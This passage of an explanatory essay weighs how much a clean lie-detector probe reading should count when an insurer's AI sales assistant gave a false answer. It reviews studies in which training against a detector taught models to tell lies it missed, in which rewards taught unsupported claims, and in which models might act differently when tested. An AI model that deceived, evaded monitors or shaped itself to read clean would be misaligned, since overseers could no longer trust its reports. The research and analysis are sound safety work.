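Developers also have a reason to set the threshold so that false alarms are rare, because each one sends a truthful reply for expensive review. In one comparison, the hit rate was about 91% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but about 68% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Setting the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore makes a clean reading weaker evidence of honesty and leaves more undetected lies for the model to learn from.

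### What the trained models did

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training it on the preferences. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a second model scores them by predicting what the labellers would prefer, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In off-policy preference training, the model learns only from the prepared pairs, without writing any replies during training.

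GPT-4o then judged whether the finished models' replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time. A reply counted as deceptive if the facts in the instructions directly contradicted it. Nobody tested what the models believed, so the figures may include some honest errors.

| Model | Detector's hit rate in training | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none used | 22% |
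| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The on-policy models gave deceptive replies to more than 85% of questions when the detector's hit rate was below about 70%, and to under 25% when it was above 80%. The paper is inconsistent about where this abrupt change happens, putting it at a hit rate of 60% in one place and 75% in another. The judge disagreed with people often enough that a deception rate as low as 8% is hard to tell from zero.

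The model trained with the 57% detector lied in 93% of its replies. Given the detector's hit rate, indiscriminate lying would have earned a reward of about 0.3 per reply, much less than telling the truth. The model had clearly learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector tended to miss.

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that off-policy training gave deception rates below 25% at the hit rates Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, and at most 65% across all the hit rates they tried. The original model's rate was 22%, so where the rate after training was close to 25%, off-policy training had mostly avoided making the model worse. Many of the original model's deceptive replies came in conversations where the instructions said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie, and others were trivial.

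### When the training produced honest models

A detector with a high hit rate leaves few examples of successful deception to learn from. At a 95% hit rate, only 5 in every 100 deceptive replies reach the labeller who prefers them, compared with 43 at a 57% hit rate. With only 5, the model that predicts the labellers' preferences has trouble learning what those replies have in common. The protection also depends on how well that model learns. When Cundy and Gleave gave it more exact information about the rewards, the detector needed a hit rate of about 75% to keep the trained model mostly honest, up from about 60%.

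These levels are hard for existing probes to reach. The 2025 probe detected around 70% of the lies that models were instructed to tell, which is close to the range of detection rates at which on-policy training made models deceptive.

The second factor is how much the model explores. On-policy training scores each of the model's own attempts, giving it direct feedback on which ones succeed. In off-policy training, the model sees one pair of replies per question, so it has little chance to separate what made a lie succeed from the rest of the reply. The off-policy model's deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the labellers preferred deceptive replies. Cundy and Gleave infer that it had learned the labellers' general preference for deception but had largely failed to adapt to the detector.

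The remaining factor is how strongly training holds the model to an honest reference model, which is an earlier version of itself. On-policy training maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the reference model's. A larger β holds the model closer. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

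Suppose the reference model tells the truth 99 times in 100 and an undetected lie once. The lie earns one point more than the truth, so training multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, that factor is about 7 and the trained model lies 7% of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and it lies almost always. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the calculation shows how a small difference in reward can outweigh the reference model's honesty when the pull toward that model is weak. The pull also helps only if the reference model is honest. If it told undetected lies one time in five, the trained model would lie about 65% of the time even with β at 0.5.

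In the experiments, when the detector caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, around 90% of the on-policy model's replies were undetected deception. The paper reports that this share fell towards zero as β rose, though *Avoiding AI Deception* says it levelled off at about 25%. The value of β mattered much less with a detector that caught 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference to off-policy training.

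Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector hit rate above 90% on the kind of replies in question, off-policy training, and a strong pull towards a trusted and honest reference model. They also recommend keeping at least one other monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. Their own probe's AUROC of 0.993 makes the 90% look easier to reach than it is, because the probe was tested on conversations of the same kind as those it had learned from, and probes often do far worse on unfamiliar lies.

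Cundy and Gleave also tried a version in which the developer skips the careful check and treats every flagged reply as a lie. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 checks. The results were similar until the hit rate passed 90%, when deception increased again. By that point the detector was also flagging many truthful replies, and they suspect that these false alarms gave the model extra information about the detector. The results are preliminary, but they matter for the insurer's defence because a model trained this way has a reason to produce low-scoring replies even when it is telling the truth. A low score may therefore partly reflect a habit of style.

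### Whose activations the detector read

Cundy and Gleave scored a trained model's reply by giving the text to the original model and applying the probe to that model's activations. Their main results therefore show that training can produce false replies that pass a fixed detector, but not that the trained model knew the replies were false or had learned to hide such knowledge in its own activations. An appendix plots scores taken from three trained models' own activations but doesn't discuss them.

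The insurer's engineers read the assistant's own activations, so these results do not apply directly to their probe. The probe might reveal more, because the assistant may hold a belief that does not show in its text, or less, because training could have changed the activations the probe depends on.

The insurer's argument would have a more basic problem if it had used a probe like Cundy and Gleave's, which they trained to flag any reply that contradicts the assistant's instructions. The answer about the heart condition contradicted the policy wording, so the probe should have flagged it whether the assistant had lied or misread the clause. A clean reading would have been a miss, so it would not have been evidence of good faith. The insurer would have to show that its probe had learned to distinguish lies from mistakes, not just true replies from false ones.

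Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured what training does to a model's own activations, though for abusive language rather than lies. They had a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters write five replies to each of 10,000 abusive comments, then trained it to prefer the reply a probe scored as least toxic over the one the probe scored as most toxic. For comparison, they trained another copy on pairs chosen by a classifier that read only the text. New probes fitted to the finished models had an AUROC of 0.926 after training with one probe, 0.992 after training with ten probes that chose the pairs together, and 0.770 after training with the text classifier.

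Wehner and Fritz's findings are encouraging for a company that trains with a probe. They suggest that a model learning to tell good replies from bad ones by their probe scores benefits from keeping the features that the probe reads. When they instead penalised the model's probe score directly as it learned to imitate text, the probes used in training lost a little accuracy, but newly fitted ones recovered most or all of it. If the same were true of lies, the insurer could fit a new probe after training and trust it about as much as one fitted before.

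Training against the text classifier, which used no probe, damaged later probe readings more than training against a probe did, so a supplier's assurance that it never used a lie detector would not be enough to establish the training premise. These results come from a single run of each experiment on one small model, and Wehner and Fritz call them noisy. Toxicity also differs from lying because it is visible in the text. A model can hardly stay toxic while appearing polite, but it can tell a lie that looks exactly like a mistake. Cooney and colleagues found that even newly fitted probes did poorly on models trained to lie.

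### Scores that were low but not normal

The model that gave deceptive replies 93% of the time produced hardly any that its detector would flag at the threshold used in training. Before training, the detector missed 43% of deceptive replies, so a clean reading was a little over twice as common among truthful replies as among deceptive ones. After training, almost every reply got a clean reading, so clean readings were about equally common in both groups (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Anyone who relied on the detector's original hit rate would have greatly overestimated how strongly a clean reading from this model indicated a truthful reply.

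The model had learned to stay below the threshold, but many of these replies still scored much higher than truthful replies to the same questions. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower threshold would still have caught many of the lies, though with more false alarms. The customer therefore has another reason to ask for raw scores and not just a verdict of "below 0.50".

A raised score does not prove lying, however. The off-policy model in the table also scored well above the truthful examples, although 85% of its replies were truthful. The on-policy model trained with the 95% detector scored very similarly to truthful replies. If the insurer's 0.18 turned out to be high for an honest answer, that would be a reason to examine how the supplier had trained the assistant, but would not by itself show that the assistant had lied.

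### Honest, lying undetected or misleading by habit

A model may give a clean reading after detector-assisted training because the training made it honest. *Features as Rewards* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It describes rewarding a model for withdrawing or correcting claims that probes had marked as probably invented, and reports 58% fewer such claims. Part of that improvement came from generating 32 candidate replies and choosing the best. The training also targeted invented claims in general, whether or not the model believed them, so the result shows that probe scores can guide a model towards accuracy, which is somewhat different from stopping it from lying.

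Even successful training gives little weight to the insurer's clean reading of a reply that everyone agrees was false. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when the trained models did give deceptive replies, they almost never set off the detector used in their training. So if an assistant gives 92 truthful replies and 8 false ones, nearly all of the 8 will have clean readings, whether they are lies or mistakes. The training record may be a good reason to think that this assistant seldom lies, but the reading is almost no help in deciding whether the disputed reply was a lie.

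The second explanation is that the model still lies but the detector no longer flags it. The replies of Cundy and Gleave's more deceptive models fit this explanation, although nobody established what the models believed. Wehner and Fritz also cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning against a monitor taught a model to evade it. Even without special training, adversarial inputs, meaning text designed to mislead a classifier, can lower a detector's score, as Cundy and Gleave confirmed with their own probe.

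Finally, the model may mislead people out of habit, without believing that what it says is false. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training led it to write loan summaries that misled a monitor, and they think it more likely learned a reflex than planned to deceive. They argue that ordinary training on examples shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a FAR.AI newsletter, describes a related effect in which models that learned to cheat at a task also came to regard the cheating as honest. If the insurer's assistant had changed in that way, its clean reading would be accurate.

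Some tests can help distinguish a habit from a lie. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, when it really wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The insurer could similarly have test customers tell the assistant that they have read the exclusion. If the assistant still says they are covered, it is probably answering by habit, since a lying salesman would be unlikely to repeat a claim that the customer had just shown to be false. If it becomes accurate whenever a customer seems well informed, that suggests it is taking account of what the customer believes. But it might only have noticed the clause because the customer mentioned it, so the test would also need customers who seem knowledgeable but do not mention the exclusion.

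If the cause was habit, the assistant did not lie, and any blame belongs to the people who trained it. The insurer may have rewarded it for closing sales, or the supplier may have trained it to please users before the insurer bought it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to check, before training begins, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, a coding task and school mathematics, so nobody yet knows whether the check would work on a commercial sales assistant. If it does, a developer who skipped it will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the result.

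### Larger models and real products

Cundy and Gleave ran their full procedure on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three sizes were mostly honest when the detector's hit rate was above 90%, but the results varied too much to show a trend with size. They trained and tested the models on the same kind of conversation, using a single artificial dataset. They expect the same three factors to matter elsewhere, but not necessarily the same turning point. Their labellers followed a fixed rule, and they did not measure how useful the replies were, whereas a real sales assistant is rewarded for many things besides telling the truth.

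Researchers disagree about how soon the problem will arise in leading models. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to use lie detectors in training more and more as deception gets harder to spot. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, disagrees in his February 2026 essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He would be very surprised to see leading developers train on model internals in the near future, because they would have to change complicated and highly optimised systems. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days' work, and Nanda partly conceded the point. He also writes, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust," and lists basic things he does not know, including whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one.

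Training with a lie detector could produce either more or less honesty in larger models than in small ones. Cundy and Gleave's probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on their smallest model and 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model, though they only tested the probe on the larger model and did not train that model. Better detectors should make honest outcomes more likely. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, so they might learn which lies a detector misses even when it misses very few. Developers of modern reasoning models also tend to use a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that penalty helped keep the small models honest during on-policy training.

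## How far to discount a clean reading when the training history is unknown

The insurer and its customer probably don't know how the supplier trained the assistant. They can still estimate how much the clean reading counts by assigning probabilities to the possible training histories and checking how much the result depends on them.

Write t for the probe's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate. An honest error gets a clean reading unless the probe raises a false alarm, so its chance of one is 1 − f. A lie gets a clean reading only when the probe misses it, so its chance is 1 − t. The likelihood ratio of a clean reading is therefore

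(1 − f) / (1 − t)

With f at 1% and the first reported hit rate of 96%, the 2025 probe's ratio is 0.99 / 0.04, or about 25. At the 73.2% hit rate that Cooney and colleagues found, the ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.268, or about 3.7.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds of a mistake rather than a lie before anyone ran the probe gives the odds after the reading. If a mistake and a lie seemed equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 25 makes the odds 25 to 1 in favour of a mistake, or about a 4% probability that the assistant lied. A ratio of 3.7 leaves about a 21% probability. Someone who knew that the supplier had rewarded the assistant for sales might initially think a lie three times as likely as a mistake. For that person, a ratio of 3.7 lowers the probability of a lie from 75% to 45%.

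The ratio depends much more on how many lies the probes miss than on their false-alarm rate. Nobody knows how often honest errors set off these probes, but if the rate were 10% instead of 1%, the ratio would only fall from 3.7 to 3.4.

### Adding the training history

The hit rate comes from tests on models that nobody had trained to pass the probe. The assistant's training may have shaped it to read clean, meaning that, intentionally or not, it made the assistant's lies much more likely to score below the threshold. Let a be the probability that the assistant was shaped in this way, given that it lied, and let m be the probe's miss rate on lies from such a model.

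A lie can now get a clean reading with or without shaping. With probability 1 − a there was no shaping, and the probe misses the lie at its ordinary rate of 1 − t. With probability a there was, and the probe misses it at the rate m. The likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − f) / ((1 − a)(1 − t) + a × m)

The top line stays the same because 99% of honest errors already get a clean reading, and shaping could raise that share by at most one percentage point.

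Both a and m are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for commercial assistants. The calculations here set m at 95%, which is pessimistic but has some support. Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive models got past the detector used in their training almost every time, though that detector read the original model's activations, not their own.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, ten versions of a small model learned to claim that a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules when it did not, because training rewarded the claim without checking it. A probe of the model's activations, fitted before this training, estimated whether the conclusion followed. After the training, it agreed with the false answer in 55% to 98% of cases. A lie detector that looked for a conflict between the probe and the answer would have found none in those cases. The training did not use a detector, so a company's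 training can make a model read clean even if the company has never used a detector.

At the 2025 probe's corrected hit rate of 73.2%, if a is 20%, the denominator is 0.8 × 0.268 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.40, and the ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.4. If a is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6. Starting from even odds, the probability of a lie is 29% when a is 20% and 38% when a is 50%, compared with 21% for a model known to be unshaped. The table gives the ratio for other values of a and for better probes, with f at 1% and m at 95% throughout.

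| Chance of shaping, given a lie (a) | Hit rate 73.2% | Hit rate 96% | Hit rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 25 | no limit |
| 5% | 3.3 | 12 | 21 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

A small chance of shaping weakens a clean reading from a good probe much more than one from a mediocre probe. At a 5% chance, the ratio for the probe with the 96% hit rate falls by more than half, while the ratio for the other probe falls by about a tenth. The good probe misses so few ordinary lies that even a few shaped ones make up most of its misses.

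The result is also sensitive to m. If m were 55%, the lowest figure in *Honesty Is a Race*, a 20% chance of shaping would lower the ratio only from 3.7 to about 3.1.

### The ceiling and the break-even points

No improvement to the probe can make up for the training history beyond a certain point. The term (1 − a)(1 − t) can't be negative, so the bottom line of the formula is never smaller than a × m. The ratio can therefore never be larger than

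(1 − f) / (a × m)

and it reaches this ceiling only if t is 100%, meaning that the probe never misses a lie by an unshaped model. When a is 20%, the ceiling is 0.99 / 0.19, or about 5.2. When a is 50%, replacing the mediocre probe with a perfect one only raises the ratio from 1.6 to 2.1, so the insurer would do better to spend its money finding out how its supplier trained the assistant.

The ceiling is a serious obstacle to the strong hope, which requires a ratio of 19 when starting from even odds. A perfect probe can't reach that ratio once a is above about 5.5%, and a probe with a 96% hit rate can't once a is above about 1.3%.

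Scoring the same reply again with similar probes doesn't help much. If training shaped the assistant to pass one probe, it would probably pass the others, so the maximum weight that ten clean readings deserve could be nearly the same as for one.

The formula can also be turned round to show how large a must be before the reading falls below a given value. For a ratio of L, the break-even point is

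a = ((1 − f) / L − (1 − t)) / (m − (1 − t))

A ratio of 3 is a useful threshold because it would bring the person who started at 75% down to even odds. The ratio drops below 3 once *a* passes about 9% with a hit rate of 73.2%, or about 32% with a hit rate of 96%. The insurer's own probe, which caught 60% of the lies in its imaginary trial, has a ratio of only 2.5 before any discount, so it falls below the threshold however the assistant was trained.

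### Why the figure must assume a lie

Among assistants that lied, a is the share whose training makes them read clean. Estimating it from the share of all commercial assistants with such training could be far off, because the same training may change how much a model lies. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the probe failed on the models that had become dishonest. On those that ended up honest, including some that had gone through a dishonest phase, it remained 91% to 99.6% accurate at its original cutoff.

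An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Lies are presumably much rarer in commercial assistants than in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, so this example scales the experiments' deception rates down to 22 lies per 10,000 replies without a detector, 8 after training with a good detector and 93 after training with a poor one. It also assumes that each assistant makes 22 honest errors per 10,000 replies, and that any lies left after training with a detector are shaped to pass it.

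In another example, ten suppliers each have an assistant that gives 10,000 replies. Eight suppliers never used a detector in training, one used a good detector and one used a poor one. The assistants tell 277 lies in total, and 101 of those come from the two trained with detectors. So a is 36%, although only 20% of the assistants were trained with detectors. If both of those suppliers had used good detectors, a would be 8%.

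Training also changes the odds of a lie before anyone runs the probe. The next table uses the same example and the probe with the 73.2% hit rate to show the probability that a false reply is a lie.

| How the supplier trained the assistant | Lies per 10,000 replies | Honest errors | Chance of a lie before the reading | Chance of a lie after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 22 | 22 | 50% | 21% |
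| Good detector, mostly honest model | 8 | 22 | 27% | 26% |
| Poor detector, mostly evasive model | 93 | 22 | 81% | 80% |

The clean reading makes a real difference only for the assistant trained without a detector. For the other two, the judgement depends almost entirely on whether the supplier's training worked.

When nobody knows which supplier made the assistant, a and the starting odds have to come from the same set of assumptions. If one of the original ten assistants gives a false reply, the chance that the reply is a lie is 56% before the clean reading and 40% after it. Someone who assumed even odds, and set a at 20% because two of the ten assistants had been through detector-assisted training, would get 29% after the reading. Most of the gap between 40% and 29% comes from treating the evasive assistant as no more likely than the others to have lied.

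### What could inform the estimate

The most useful thing to know is whether and how a detector's verdicts affected the training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image and language models of up to 32 billion parameters to avoid unwanted behaviour, using the models' internal representations as part of the training signal. The original probe stayed largely reliable unless training directly adjusted the activations to lower the probe's score. In that case it became much less reliable, though newly fitted probes could usually still detect the behaviour.

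If the same held for lies, a supplier that could document the milder kind of training would have a good case for a lower m. With m at 50% and a at 20%, the ratio for the probe with the 73.2% hit rate would be about 3.1, most of its undiscounted value. But the language models in that study were learning to avoid flattery, cheating at tasks and harmful content, which are easier to recognise from the outside than a lie. Cundy and Gleave's probe never adjusted activations either, yet some of their models learned to write false replies that it did not flag.

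Neel Nanda doubts that leading developers will soon train on model internals, which is a reason to discount clean readings from their models only a little. That discount may need to increase, though. Fel and colleagues list a growing number of published methods that use internal features in training, either as rewards or to choose the training data, and they argue for doing more of it.

The reward for an undetected falsehood matters even if the supplier never used a detector. *Honesty Is a Race* compares the reward a model gets for a claim that nobody checks with the reward it can expect for an honest answer that must pass a check. Suppose the supplier's training gave one point whenever the assistant said "you're covered", but gave one point for "you're not covered" only if the assistant cited the right exclusion, which it managed 70% of the time. The honest answer would then be worth 0.7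 points on average and the false one a full point, so training would push the assistant towards telling everyone they were covered. Giving 1.5 points for a correctly cited exclusion would raise the honest answer's average to 1.05, so training would favour honesty instead.

In the experiments, runs usually ended in near-total dishonesty when the honest answer started out worth much less than the false one, and never did when it started out worth more. An investigator could therefore learn a good deal about both a and the starting odds from the supplier's reward scheme, but would learn less if the two rewards were close. In one setting where the honest answer was worth 93% as much as the false one, only one of two runs recovered its honesty. A sales assistant's rewards would also be harder to reduce to two numbers.

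A supplier may also have exposed its model to a monitor by accident. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough such grading would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. But it disclosed that some training runs had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Written reasoning is different from activations, but the episode suggests that a policy against training on a monitor's output isn't enough to justify setting a at zero. The insurer would need to know whether anyone had checked that its supplier followed such a policy.

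Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* shows how an outsider might give a developer's own investigation partial credit. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is one person's judgement about the affected models, but the same approach would work for a. Suppose a supplier discovered that its graders had been seeing a lie detector's scores, and that this raised a from 5% to 30%. The ratio for the probe with the 73.2% hit rate would drop from 3.3 to 2.1. An investigation that removed 80% of the increase would lower a to 10% and raise the ratio to 2.9.

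The insurer should also consider every company that helped train the assistant. One firm may have trained the underlying model, another adapted it for customer service, and the insurer itself tuned it on old sales chats. If each stage independently had a 7% chance of producing an assistant that later lied, the chance that at least one did would be about 20%. An assurance from the insurer alone would cover only one of the three stages.

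Testing can help estimate m, but outsiders may find it hard to do well. Cooney and colleagues set out the steps from a measured miss rate to a claim about what a deployed model believes. One requirement is that testers put at least as much pressure on the detector as the model's real training did. Testers usually have far less computing power and data than a leading developer, so their test models may be easier to catch. Another requirement is that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. A capable model that recognised the test might tell obvious lies there and subtler ones to customers. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection. If models did this, the estimate of the ordinary miss rate in the formula would also be too low.

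### Objections to the discount

Leaving a out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, which is a much bolder claim about how the supplier trained the assistant than the customer's 20%. The insurer could still object that the 20% is arbitrary and weakens a measured result, but the break-even points mean that nobody has to agree on an exact figure. With a hit rate of 96%, people who put a at 5% and at 25% would both conclude that the ratio was above 3. With a hit rate of 73.2%, they would disagree, and they would know that they needed to find out how the supplier had trained the assistant.

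The choice of a can change the conclusion only within limits. With the probe that catches 73.2% of lies and m at 95%, the ratio stays between 1.04 and 3.7 for any value of a. From even odds, the probability of a lie after a clean reading is then between 21% and 49%, so the discount can make the reading almost worthless but can't turn it into evidence of guilt.

A second objection, that the discount would discredit all forensic evidence because somebody could in principle have beaten almost any test, fails because a is close to zero for most tests. Nobody can train a driver's blood to show less alcohol than it contains. A language model's developer, however, determines the activations that the probe reads, and may have had a similar probe available during training.

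The discount has much less effect on alarms, so lie detectors are still useful. If a is 20%, the share of lies that the probe flags falls from 73.2% to about 60%. With false alarms still at 1%, an alarm is then 60 times as common among lies as among honest errors, down from 73 times. If a is 50%, it is still 39 times as common.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. A small supplier may have trained its assistant honestly but kept poor records. The discount puts that supplier at a real disadvantage, because its clean reading counts for less than it would if the training history were known. But discounting the reading is not an accusation. At worst, it leaves the dispute roughly where it was before anyone ran the probe, and the insurer can still rely on other evidence, such as how the assistant answers the same question when no sale is at stake.

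Treating missing records as proof that no shaping took place would also be unfair, because a careful supplier that admitted using a detector in training would have its clean reading discounted more than a supplier that had kept no records. Suppliers would then have a reason not to keep records. It makes sense to treat a supplier that never kept records differently from one that has them and refuses to show them, because a refusal suggests that the records might be damaging and so is a reason to raise *a*.

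### When to give a range and when to give no weight

A range is the right answer when the investigator has a hit rate for this kind of lie in this assistant and some evidence about its training. Suppose the insurer's 60% hit rate had held up on lies told to make a sale. The supplier says it never used a detector in training and provides its reward scheme, but nobody has checked its logs. An investigator might reasonably put *a* between 5% and 30%. The likelihood ratio would then be between 2.3 and 1.8, and starting from even odds, the probability of a lie would be between 30% and 36%. The reading would count slightly in the insurer's favour, and the customer could see how little the result depended on the disputed figure.

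Someone who needs a single number can average their estimates of a, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This works because the chance that a lie gets a clean reading rises in a straight line with a. A person with no idea, who thought every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, would use 50%, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 for the insurer's probe. A range is still better in a report that others will rely on, since they may know more about the supplier or start from different odds.

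In some cases the reading should get no weight. If the probe catches only about 5% of the kind of lie in dispute, as the older probe seems to have done with Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, the ratio is about 1.04 whatever the training history. The reading should also get no weight if the supplier trained the assistant with the probe now offered in its defence and any remaining lies were ones the probe missed. If nobody has measured the hit rate on relevant lies, there is no sound figure to put into the formula, and discounting a guess would only make it look more precise.

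How strong a reading needs to be also depends on its purpose. A ratio of 2 might reasonably decide a small compensation claim in which the other evidence was evenly balanced, but it would be far too weak for a regulator deciding whether to let the assistant go on advising thousands of customers. If the regulator thought a lie and a mistake equally likely and wanted the probability of a lie below 5%, it could disregard the reading once it judged a to be above 5.5%, because even a perfect probe could not meet that standard.

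## When the party that benefits produces the reading

The calculations so far assume that the insurer's engineers ran one test on the disputed reply and reported whatever it showed. The customer has only their word for this. The insurer chose the test, ran it on its own computers and wrote the report, and it keeps £3,000 if the customer accepts the result.

The report can mislead its reader even if nobody lies. An engineer who sees the reply flagged can usually find a respectable reason to doubt the result, such as a badly chosen layer, and will try again, but has no reason to keep looking after a clean reading.

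### What the insurer can choose

The insurer probably didn't save the assistant's activations during the original chat, because storing thousands of numbers for every token at every layer would be expensive. Engineers can recompute them by running the saved conversation back through the model, which is how Goyal and colleagues obtained activations for their lie-detection tests. The recomputed numbers should closely match the originals if the model version is the same. But a complaint about a wrong answer gives the insurer good reason to update its assistant, and a reading taken after the update would come from a different model.

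The engineers also choose the prompt used for the reading. When the assistant answered the customer, its instructions included the policy wording, with the exclusion. If the engineers replayed only the question and the reply, the prompt would lack the exclusion, and the model would have much less reason to treat the answer as false. A low score would then be very weak evidence about the original conversation.

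The party that benefits from a clean reading also chooses the probe, the layer and the tokens to average. Natarajan and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the instructions used to train a probe. An engineer can therefore easily build several respectable probes that disagree. In a model with 60 layers, each of those probes has 60 possible versions, one per layer.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the score is worse than any of these. If the reply had scored 0.55, the engineers could have cleared it by setting the threshold at 0.60. Engineers who always move the threshold above the score clear every lie and every honest error, so their clean reading has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

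Finally, the insurer chooses which results to disclose. This choice can ruin the evidence even if the engineers did everything else properly, and the damage is easy to calculate.

### One pass out of five

Suppose the engineers try five probes, each with the corrected hit rate of 73.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and report one that gives a clean reading. Suppose also that the probes are independent, meaning that whether one of them misses a particular lie has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that all five catch a lie is

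0.732⁵ ≈ 0.21

So about 79% of lies get at least one clean reading, and an honest error is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio of the reported pass is therefore 1 / 0.79, or about 1.3, compared with 3.7 for a single test. The table shows how quickly a clean reading loses its value as evidence.

| Probes tried | Lies with at least one clean reading | Likelihood ratio of the reported pass | Chance of a lie, starting from even odds |
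|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3.7 | 21% |
| 2 | 46% | 2.2 | 32% |
| 3 | 61% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 5 | 79% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 10 | 96% | 1.05 | 49% |

The customer doesn't know which row applies. If he thinks the engineers are equally likely to have tried one probe or five, he can average the two shares of lies to get 53%, which gives a ratio of about 1.9.

All five results together would be far more informative than the one the insurer picked. If the probes were independent, five clean readings would have a likelihood ratio of about 690 in favour of honest error. One clean reading and four flags would be very strong evidence of a lie, since 38% of lies would produce that pattern but only about 5 in 100 million honest errors would. In either case, the insurer could truthfully write "the probe scored 0.18, below the threshold".

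Real probes tend to miss the same lies because they read the same activations and are often trained on similar examples. Five copies of one probe would always agree, so a pass picked as the best result would keep its full ratio of 3.7, but disclosing all five passes would add nothing. Suppose instead that the five probes behave like copies on half of all replies and independently on the other half. A hand-picked pass then has a ratio of about 1.9, and five disclosed passes out of five have a ratio of about 7.2. Correlation reduces the harm of hiding results, but it also removes most of the benefit of running several probes.

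The problem is worse if some probes catch fewer lies than others. If one of the five catches only 5% of lies told to make a sale, that probe alone will pass the other 95%, and the clean reading in the report is most likely to come from it.

Picking the best of many results can be legitimate. Goyal and colleagues trained each of their probes 64 times, and some of their charts show only the best run, because they wanted to know how much an auditor could achieve. They state this openly and give averages over all the runs in other charts, so readers can allow for the selection.

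### The friendly polygrapher

Courts faced a similar problem with the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. A defence lawyer can privately hire an examiner to test a client, then offer the result as evidence if the client passes or keep it confidential if the client fails.

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Martin Orne argued that these private tests would catch fewer liars. Matte and Reuss (1990), in *A Field Study of the 'Friendly Polygraphist' Concept*, describe two reasons behind this criticism. The polygraph relies on fear of detection, and a guilty client has little to fear from a test whose bad result will stay secret. The examiner may also lean towards finding clients truthful so that their lawyers will hire the examiner again. Matte and Reuss complain that Orne cited no research for his theory. A California appeals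 court nevertheless adopted the theory in *People v. Adams* (1975) and excluded a private test, although it was satisfied with how the examiner had carried out the test.

To test the idea, Matte and Reuss reviewed 258 polygraph cases from the Buffalo police and Matte's own firm, and kept the 122 that a confession, a conviction or further investigation had later resolved. Matte's firm had carried out 39 of these tests for defence lawyers. Of those clients, 34 tested as deceptive, three tested as truthful and two had inconclusive results. Matte and Reuss then compared the scores of guilty people in three groups, with more negative scores being stronger signs of deception. The average was −9.38 for the 34 defence clients, −9.10 for 13 people tested by the police and −9.90 for 15 commercial cases. If the defence clients had been less afraid, their scores should have been closer to zero than those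 of the other groups.

The figures count against the suggestion that private examiners always please the client, since Matte's firm gave bad news to 34 of 39 clients. They are much weaker evidence about how many liars pass, because the comparison covers only guilty people whom the examiners had already judged deceptive. A liar who passed would be left out. That person would also have little reason to confess afterwards, and the case might well be among the 136 that were never resolved. A study designed this way could find identical scores in all three groups even if private tests missed far more liars.

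Matte and Reuss also summarise data that the psychologist David Raskin and colleagues published in 1977. In one sample, 78% of defence tests and 76% of police tests gave a truthful result. In two others, defence clients scored as more deceptive on average than the comparison group, and the difference was statistically significant in one. This is the opposite of what Orne's hypothesis predicts. But people who agree to a private test may differ from people tested by the police, and similar pass rates don't show that similar shares of liars passed. Truthful results made up 78% of Raskin's defence sample and 8% of Matte's, so the pass rate clearly depends heavily on the mix of cases.

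The people defending private tests had an interest in the answer. Matte sold polygraph tests, had conducted the 34 defence tests whose scores the study compared, and was evaluating a technique he had developed. The study appeared in the journal of the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body. The association later discussed the friendly-examiner hypothesis in a brief asking the Alaska Court of Appeals to uphold the admission of polygraph evidence that favoured a defendant. Its lawyer introduces the brief in Vaughan (2014), *APA Amicus Brief Submitted to Alaska Court of Appeals*. These interests don't make the findings false, but a quick search found no later review by anyone without such an interest.

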